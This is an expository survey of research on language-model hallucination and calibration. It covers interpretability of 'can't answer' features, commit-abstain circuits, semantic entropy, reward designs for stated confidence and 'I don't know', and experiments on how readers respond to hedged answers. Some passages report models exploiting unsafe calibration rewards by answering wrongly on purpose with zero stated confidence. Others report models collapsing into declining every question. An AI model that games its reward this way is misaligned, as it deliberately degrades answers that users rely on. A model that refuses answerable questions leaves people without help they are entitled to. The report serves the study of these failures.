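In a separate search, researchers found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, so it gave a useful but unreliable warning of error. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model therefore had some representation of missing information before it gave the wrong answer.

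### A familiar name with missing facts

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. When the model continued a sentence about him, as a base model would, it wrote "Pickleball". As a chat assistant, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of him.

The refusal came from "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

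The researchers tested this explanation by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, although the model could not recall a paper of his. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

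This may explain some invented references, which the singleton rate of Kalai and colleagues does not explain well. A model may have seen an author's name thousands of times without learning the titles of the author's papers. If familiarity with the name is enough to switch off the refusal, the model will fill in a plausible title. Chat models should then hallucinate most often about half-familiar names, and less often about unknown ones like Edith Marlowe. Ferrando and colleagues can't test this prediction with their main data, because they discarded the names about which the model got only one fact right.

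The evidence for this account comes from a few prompts, and some interventions did not have the expected effects. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to produce interesting effects. The Anthropic researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

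### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining more systematically. They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions were about unsolved problems or future events, or came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information.

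The researchers measured the choice just before the first word of the reply. They listed 17 tokens that usually open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the difference between the highest logit in each group:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

Here *c*\* is the top token that starts an answer and *a*\* is the top token that starts an admission of ignorance. A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made *c*\* about 26 times as likely as *a*\*. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model did next.

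The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Every attention head and MLP sublayer adds to the activations, so the researchers could split the margin into a contribution from each component. In the early and middle layers, the total moved further toward answering, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. For those questions, the total dropped sharply only after about 80% of the layers. For the unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% and then dropped too late to prevent an answer.

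To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate that could reduce its contribution. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once pushing every gate to open and once pushing every gate to close. They labeled components commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the push to close, and abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite the push to open. The two groups together made up 2% to 12% of each model's components.

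The next table shows what happened on average when the researchers tripled the output of each group.

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

These results fit the labels, but both interventions reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. They changed how likely the models were to answer without making them better at identifying which questions had answers.

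Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of all decisions from declining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. If these components only pushed the model toward answering, removing them should have made it decline more often. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the components also help the model distinguish the two kinds of question. Removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for removing the same number of random components.

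The labels cause some of the confusion. The method sorts components by how their contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they push toward answering or abstaining. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes toward answering in both cases. The late drop in the margin is therefore stronger evidence for their account than the group names are.

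A model can answer an "unanswerable" question without stating a falsehood. In one of the study's case studies, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It answered that data sharing and patient engagement could. That may be more confident than the evidence allows, but it isn't clearly false. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when a person's birthday is.

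### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories followed by questions where logic determines how certain the answer should be. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box.

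The model answered all 150 prompts that called for certainty correctly, but only 206 of the 300 that called for a statement of possibility. A program that always wrote "is" would also get the perfect score, so that score is less impressive than it looks. The lower score exaggerates the overconfidence, because only 33 of the other 94 replies stated a possibility as a certainty. Of the rest, 44 listed the remaining possibilities and 17 repeated facts from the story. Without the lists and repetitions, the error rate is 14%.

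Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, to find features that were more active in one kind of story and pushed the next word toward "is" or "might". When they switched off the 20 most important uncertainty features, the share of correct "might" answers fell from 99% to 0%. Switching off the top 20 certainty features did not affect answers that called for certainty. They conclude that certainty is the model's default, supported by many features with other uses, and that a small set of features must override it for the model to express doubt.

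They then tripled the activity of the uncertainty features in the cases where the model had been wrongly certain. They also tested two other ways for the model to express doubt: replying "I don't know" and giving a confidence score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by the boost |
|---|---|---|
| "Might" or "could" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
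| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score below 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The study gives the number of errors in the first row as both 33 and 34. The first row is not surprising, because the researchers chose the features partly for pushing toward "might" and "could". The second row is better evidence that the features represent doubt more generally. The features also corrected some errors in Italian and Chinese. The scores hardly moved because the model gave "5" a probability of 95% on average in the cases it got wrong. But the model had to give the score before answering, so it is unclear what a 5 referred to.

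The story contained all the information the model needed, so this tests how the model expresses possibility rather than how it handles missing knowledge. The study covers one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

### Whether the model uses the signs that researchers find

Nguyen et al. and Mazzaccara et al. describe different failures. In the commit-abstain study, the model has information about whether a question is unanswerable, but that information has too little influence on its final choice. In Qwen3-4B, the signal of doubt is weaker when the model makes a mistake. Uncertainty features accounted for 17% of the measured activity in errors, compared with 30% in correct "might" answers. A better way of reading the model's doubt would help more with the first failure than with the second.

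Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the contributions of the components they had found. It correctly chose whether to answer or decline in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and it declined far fewer answerable questions. A similar classifier trained on random components did about as well as the margin. The useful information was therefore concentrated in the selected components, and the model lost some of it when it added up the contributions.

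This doesn't prove that the classifier was detecting the model's own uncertainty. It was trained on questions labeled answerable or unanswerable, so it could have learned to recognize topics or phrasings that tend to go with each label. Its largest gain, from 71% to 92%, was on the questions about unsolved problems and future events, where the topic is a strong clue. It gained only seven or eight points on the other two sets, and an average of about seven on two sets it had not trained on. A model may represent that a question is about the future without using that information to judge whether it can answer.

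Intervening on a feature gives better evidence that the model uses it, but a strong enough intervention can produce behavior that the feature doesn't normally cause. The most convincing cases combine several kinds of evidence. For example, the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 is active on unfamiliar names, and boosting it increases refusals while removing it reduces them. Most of this work tests models with 14 billion parameters or fewer on short questions. It doesn't show whether larger models leave as much of their internal uncertainty out of their answers, or what happens inside a model as it writes a page of advice.

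### Estimating doubt from outside

Most users can't inspect a model's activations, but they can ask it the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer tends to change when the model is asked again.

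The method groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the probability that belongs to meaning *c*. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked where Edith Marlowe was born. Four answers give Shrewsbury, three Ludlow, two Hereford and one Chester. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. If all ten answers gave Shrewsbury, it would be zero, even if every answer used different words. An entropy calculated over the exact wordings would then be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers, and would wrongly suggest great doubt.

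This example simply counts answers, while the standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, reports that it predicted errors better than the alternatives the group tested, on a range of question sets and models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. About five samples are enough, but sampling and comparing them takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

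The grouping can fail. In one of OATML's examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was none. In another, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis, where the difference matters.

Like other methods based on repeated answers, semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar acknowledged when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the study. This may help explain why, in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it identified unanswerable questions little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

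When a model repeats an error because it has learned a misconception, looking inside the model may not help either, unless it has also learned the correct answer. The small models that Joshi and colleagues trained on arithmetic had learned both.

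## Training experiments that reward admitting doubt

If rewards for accuracy or approval make models overconfident, changing only the reward during training should make them less so. Several groups have tested this on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some reward a model for stating a realistic level of confidence, and others score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

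Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores any confidence the model states, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

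where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

This is highest when *q* equals *p*. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
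| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, because an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average when the model states its confidence accurately. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, the highest possible score, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24 at best.

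Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards a model can exploit in this way. The Brier term is safe only if its weight is at most 1. With a weight of 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.08 even if the model correctly states 40% confidence, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%. Tan and colleagues report that models exploited unsafe rewards on some practical data sets.

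They also connect these rewards to the exam-style penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Stating 70% confidence is like taking a series of exams with different confidence thresholds, answering in those with thresholds below 70% and abstaining in the rest. A weighted average of the scores on these exams equals the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

### Accuracy and calibration before and after

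Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and math.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
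|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a second experiment, on math problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

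The middle row shows what a model would score if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. With 37% of its answers wrong, its calibration error would be 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50. The right-or-wrong reward neither requires nor discourages such certainty.

However, the two models differed in more than their reward. The model with the Brier term practiced stating its confidence throughout training, while the other had to state it only in the test. Asking the second model to analyze its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so a better prompt was not enough. A cleaner control would be a model that practices stating its confidence as a number but gets no reward for accurate confidence.

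### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

A calibration error of 0.21 on the other question sets is still large. Damani and colleagues also added up the confidence the model gave to mutually exclusive answers to the same question. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, as they should be, but on unfamiliar sets they were often higher.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward and found a more basic problem. The model's calibration error fell as its confidence moved toward its average accuracy, but its AUROC did not rise, meaning that it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of math problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

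Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's habits before training. Fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 50%, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. The push toward or away from a confidence value *c*ᵢ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where η*ᵢ* is the model's score for that value before conversion to a probability, π*ᵢ* is how often the model states it, *u*ᵢ is its average reward, and *J* is the average reward over all values. Take a model that states only 95% or 40%, for answers that are right 40% of the time. If it states 40% in one response out of 100, the push toward 40% is about 0.003. If it states each value half of the time, the push is about 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

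An appendix to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure. When Qwen3-14B was trained with a Brier-based reward, its average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps, while between 69% and 81% of its answers were right. The training settings had received little tuning, so this result shows only that the reward can fail.

Wang and colleagues propose a preparatory training stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each target level. They report that, across five kinds of confidence reward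 and 16 tests, starting from this stage improved both calibration and discrimination at similar accuracy.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how the reward affects abstention. They trained the same models on the same questions separately with two rewards. Both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-level reward also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the three-level reward gave 0.

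Like most of these experiments, theirs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The two-level reward gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so training doesn't favor either over the other. The three-level reward scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer and a correct answer above both, so the model learns to abstain rather than answer wrongly, but also to answer when it can.

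The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, answered without access to documents. R-Tuning, an earlier method that needs no reward, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it never answered correctly in 256 attempts.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
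| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |

The two-level reward removed nearly all abstention and increased wrong answers. Changing one value in the reward cut Llama's wrong answers by 43 points and its right answers by six, so it avoided seven or eight errors for every right answer it lost. This is strong evidence that rewarding accuracy causes models to answer when they don't know.

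After R-Tuning, Llama abstained about as often as it did after training with Wei and colleagues' three-level reward, but it gave 11 points fewer right answers and 13 points more wrong ones. Training with that reward therefore made the model better at choosing which questions to decline, not just more cautious.

### Partial credit and models that stop answering

The size of the reward for abstaining determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know", answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only if

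$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied *r* for two models on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options plus "I don't know". Before training, and without the "I don't know" option, Qwen3-4B got 67.5% right and Granite 3.3 2B, a smaller IBM model, got 46.8%. The next table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

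| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer only above | Qwen3-4B | Granite 3.3 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

At −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing right among four options, so a model has no reason to abstain, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. It lost nearly one right answer for each error it avoided, a much worse ratio than in *TruthRL*. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have been worse still, leaving about 40% right and 19% wrong. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

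Granite collapsed at 0.3 because answering every question would have earned it an average of 0.468 − 0.532, or −0.06, while abstaining every time earned 0.3. For Qwen, answering everything would have earned 0.35, slightly more than abstaining. The ideal policy for Granite was to answer only when its confidence was high, but the training pushed it toward always abstaining.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a general rule that fits this pattern. Their experiments give a model a fixed reward for a response that no checker can verify and a different reward for a verified one. In one experiment, the model earns the fixed reward by answering "I don't know" to school math problems. Across seven setups, no model gave up on verified answers if trying for them would earn more on average, at the model's original success rate, than the fixed reward. When the average was lower,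 most runs did give up on them, although some models avoided this by improving quickly enough during training.

A developer can try to prevent such a collapse by adjusting the reward for abstaining. For models that use a search engine, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers this reward toward −1 when the model abstains too often. *TIAR* (2026) sets it according to the model's success rate on each question, from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. As with the three-level reward, abstaining earns more on average than answering only when the chance of a correct answer is below 50%, but the difference in average reward between the two choices is larger.

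Training can also fail for the opposite reason, that the model almost never abstains to begin with. On open-ended math problems, Granite originally chose "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training, it never abstained, and it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong. In another run, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". With this preparation and a slightly different reward, it abstained on 39% of the problems, but right answers fell to 35%, while wrong answers fell only to 26%.

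### Selecting answers instead of retraining the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to withhold its doubtful answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They scored responses using a confidence threshold τ, giving 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They tested thresholds of 65% and 85%.

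The simplest filter uses the probability that the original model assigns to its own answer being true, as Kadavath and colleagues did, and calibrates it on 500 questions with known answers. The learned selector is a version of the same model trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Both methods score the same answers and withhold any with confidence at or below the threshold. The reinforcement learning runs instead train the model itself to answer or reply "IDK". The table gives averages over the two thresholds on 2,000 trivia questions.

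| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Abstaining every time | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors, so its gain did not come from withholding more answers. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 85%, the filter let through only two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector let through 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

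Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the original model's errors, but the best version still scored below the simple filter. The differences between the four versions varied so much from run to run that Terven and colleagues draw no conclusion about which was best. They suggest that if a model answers in every attempt at a question, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so comparing the attempts doesn't teach the model to abstain. The runs were also short, with 504 questions each, and Terven and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

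The selector did not generalize well to a second set of questions, drawn from real search queries. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43.0% of those wrong, for an average score of −0.012, so abstaining every time would have scored higher. Strict grading explains part of the low score, because it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. After correcting the grades in a reviewed sample, Terven and colleagues still could not show that the selector did better than always abstaining.

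### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A hedge can keep a doubtful answer available and warn the reader about it, whereas a selector can only show or hide the answer. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that adds such hedges for BlenderBot, a Facebook chat model that answered only about 5% of trivia questions correctly but often sounded sure.

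They trained a small network, the calibrator, to predict from BlenderBot's internal activity whether an answer was right. They also trained BlenderBot to follow a control signal for low or high worded confidence. If the calibrator gave an answer more than a 37.5% chance of being right, the system asked for confident wording, and otherwise for a hedge. When asked what kind of animal a garron is, the original model called it a type of lizard. The new system replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard." (A garron is a small horse.)

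The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793. By these figures, confident errors fell from about 917 to 44, and confident right answers from about 145 to 28. Most right answers now carried a hedge, which is a milder form of the problem with over-abstention because the reader still gets the answer.

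In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give confidence scores that match its internal confidence instead of its predicted accuracy. The model scores each sentence, and the main reward depends on how well the scores match the agreement between its repeated answers. The model also predicts how close this match will be. Among responses that match better than average, training gives up to twice as much weight to those for which this prediction was accurate. A second model then rewrites the text with hedges that fit the scores.

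A revised version of the faithfulness score measures the match, with 1 as a perfect score. The table shows averages over ten sets of questions, although the reinforcement learning used only 2,000 questions from one of them.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reward for matching confidence | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With extra weight for accurate self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
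| After rewriting with hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 with a prompt designed to bring out their uncertainty. After the training, accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Neither the original faithfulness score nor the revised one penalizes a consistent misconception stated with confidence.

### Doubt as a habit of style

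A model trained to hedge may learn which kinds of question usually call for a hedge without learning to estimate whether a particular answer is wrong. Mielke and colleagues found signs of this with the chatbot BlenderBot. A calibrator given only the question predicted whether BlenderBot's answer was correct almost as well as one also given the answer, and so did a separate model with no access to BlenderBot's internal activity. Questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" were often hard for BlenderBot, and a system can learn to hedge on those without evaluating each answer.

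With the plain matching reward, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on the question set it had trained on, but fell on most of the others, in one case from 0.54 to 0.20. That looks more like a habit learned for one kind of question than a general ability. Such a habit can still warn readers, as long as new questions resemble those the model trained on. Adding extra weight for self-prediction removed most of the difference between sets, which is better evidence that the model uses its own uncertainty.

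Liu and colleagues don't use reinforcement learning to train the wording, partly because it can make a model repeat the same few phrases, which their measure wouldn't penalize. In their evaluation, people strongly preferred the rewritten text to that of an earlier method, whose hedges were repetitive. But the second model writes the hedges, so the experiment doesn't show that a chat model can learn to write them itself.

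It is unclear how much developers use these rewards in the models they release. Researchers at Meta helped write *TruthRL*, and researchers at Google worked with Liu and colleagues, but both groups experimented on small open models rather than on a company's main chat assistant. Public reports rarely mention calibration. A reward for abstention could have produced the fall in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but so could better training data or a different default threshold.

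## Experiments on how confident wording affects readers

To measure whether readers believe a model's confident wording, researchers show people answers that differ in wording and record how likely they think each answer is to be right, how much they trust the system, or what they decide. These measures sometimes give different results. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting a chatbot's reply, checking it against another source and using it in a decision, and note that studies often conflate the three.

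A confident reply is often also longer, smoother or friendlier than a hesitant one, so an experiment that compares two whole replies can't show which of these differences affected the reader.

### What readers believe about ordinary explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. In the first experiment, 122 of them read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

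For the multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability of the chosen option. For the trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked to judge its own answer. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
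| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance (0.5). They also overestimated the models' accuracy, often giving high ratings to answers that were much less likely to be right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' calibration error was about 0.29 whether they rated their own expertise above or below 50%.

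The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover all levels of internal confidence, so participants probably saw more doubtful answers than the full question sets contain. Anyone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have been too confident for that reason alone. The selection doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because the model's internal confidence distinguished them much better on the same questions.

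The explanations may have been more one-sided because the researchers gave the model its chosen answer and asked it to explain that answer, which left little reason to mention alternatives. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that ordinary replies sound assertive for a similar reason, since a model that has given an answer continues with text that fits it.

### Varying certainty and length separately

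In the second experiment, 179 participants saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The researchers instructed the models to word the explanations as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons and had about nine words, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

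Readers' confidence closely followed the phrases, from lowest after "not sure" to highest after "sure", for all three models and both kinds of question. People evidently understand hedges in a model's answers, so the problem with the ordinary explanations was that they expressed too little doubt.

Some of the hesitant versions differed in content as well as tone. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and the right answer is their velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might move at the same speed in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader could have doubted the answer because of this argument rather than the phrase "not completely sure". The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain only the answer and the phrase.

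Length also had a separate effect on readers' confidence, which was highest with long explanations, lower with short ones, and lowest with the nine-word versions. But longer explanations did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that length made no difference to this ability.

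Longer explanations usually contain more reasons as well as more words, so word count alone doesn't explain the effect. Still, the extra reasons made readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether hedges would help if they matched the model's internal confidence. They selected ratings from the second experiment rather than running a new one. When the model's internal confidence in an answer was low, they kept only the ratings from people who had happened to see a "not sure" version. For medium confidence they kept the "somewhat sure" ratings, and for high confidence the "sure" ratings.

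In the selected ratings, readers' calibration error was much closer to the model's than it had been with ordinary explanations, and their discrimination improved for all three models. This was almost inevitable, because earlier results showed that readers' ratings follow the wording and that the model's internal confidence partly predicts its accuracy. Tying the wording to internal confidence therefore gives readers information about accuracy.

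No participant saw a whole series of matched explanations, so the simulation can't show whether people who did would learn that the hedges were informative and pay more attention to them.

Better judgments about the answers also did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after rating the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same as the model's. Participants scored 51% against GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% against PaLM 2's 47%. When they changed the answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected had been right 39% of the time. The rejected answers were less accurate than the models' answers overall, so participants had some sense of which ones to doubt, but they usually couldn't supply the correct one.

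Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence did not change this. A warning that an answer is doubtful does little to help readers decide if they have no other source of information.

### First-person doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment that asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no help from AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. Of these three groups, one saw answers without hedges, another saw some answers that expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), and the third saw some that expressed it impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

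People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less confident in its answers than people who saw no hedges. They also agreed with the answers less often and got more of the questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they relied less on the system's wrong answers, although they still relied on them to some extent.

The accuracy gain is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges may have prompted people to look more carefully or consult other sources. Whether random hedges help overall depends on how often the system is wrong. If nearly all its answers were right, the hedges would be more likely to make people reject a right answer than a wrong one.

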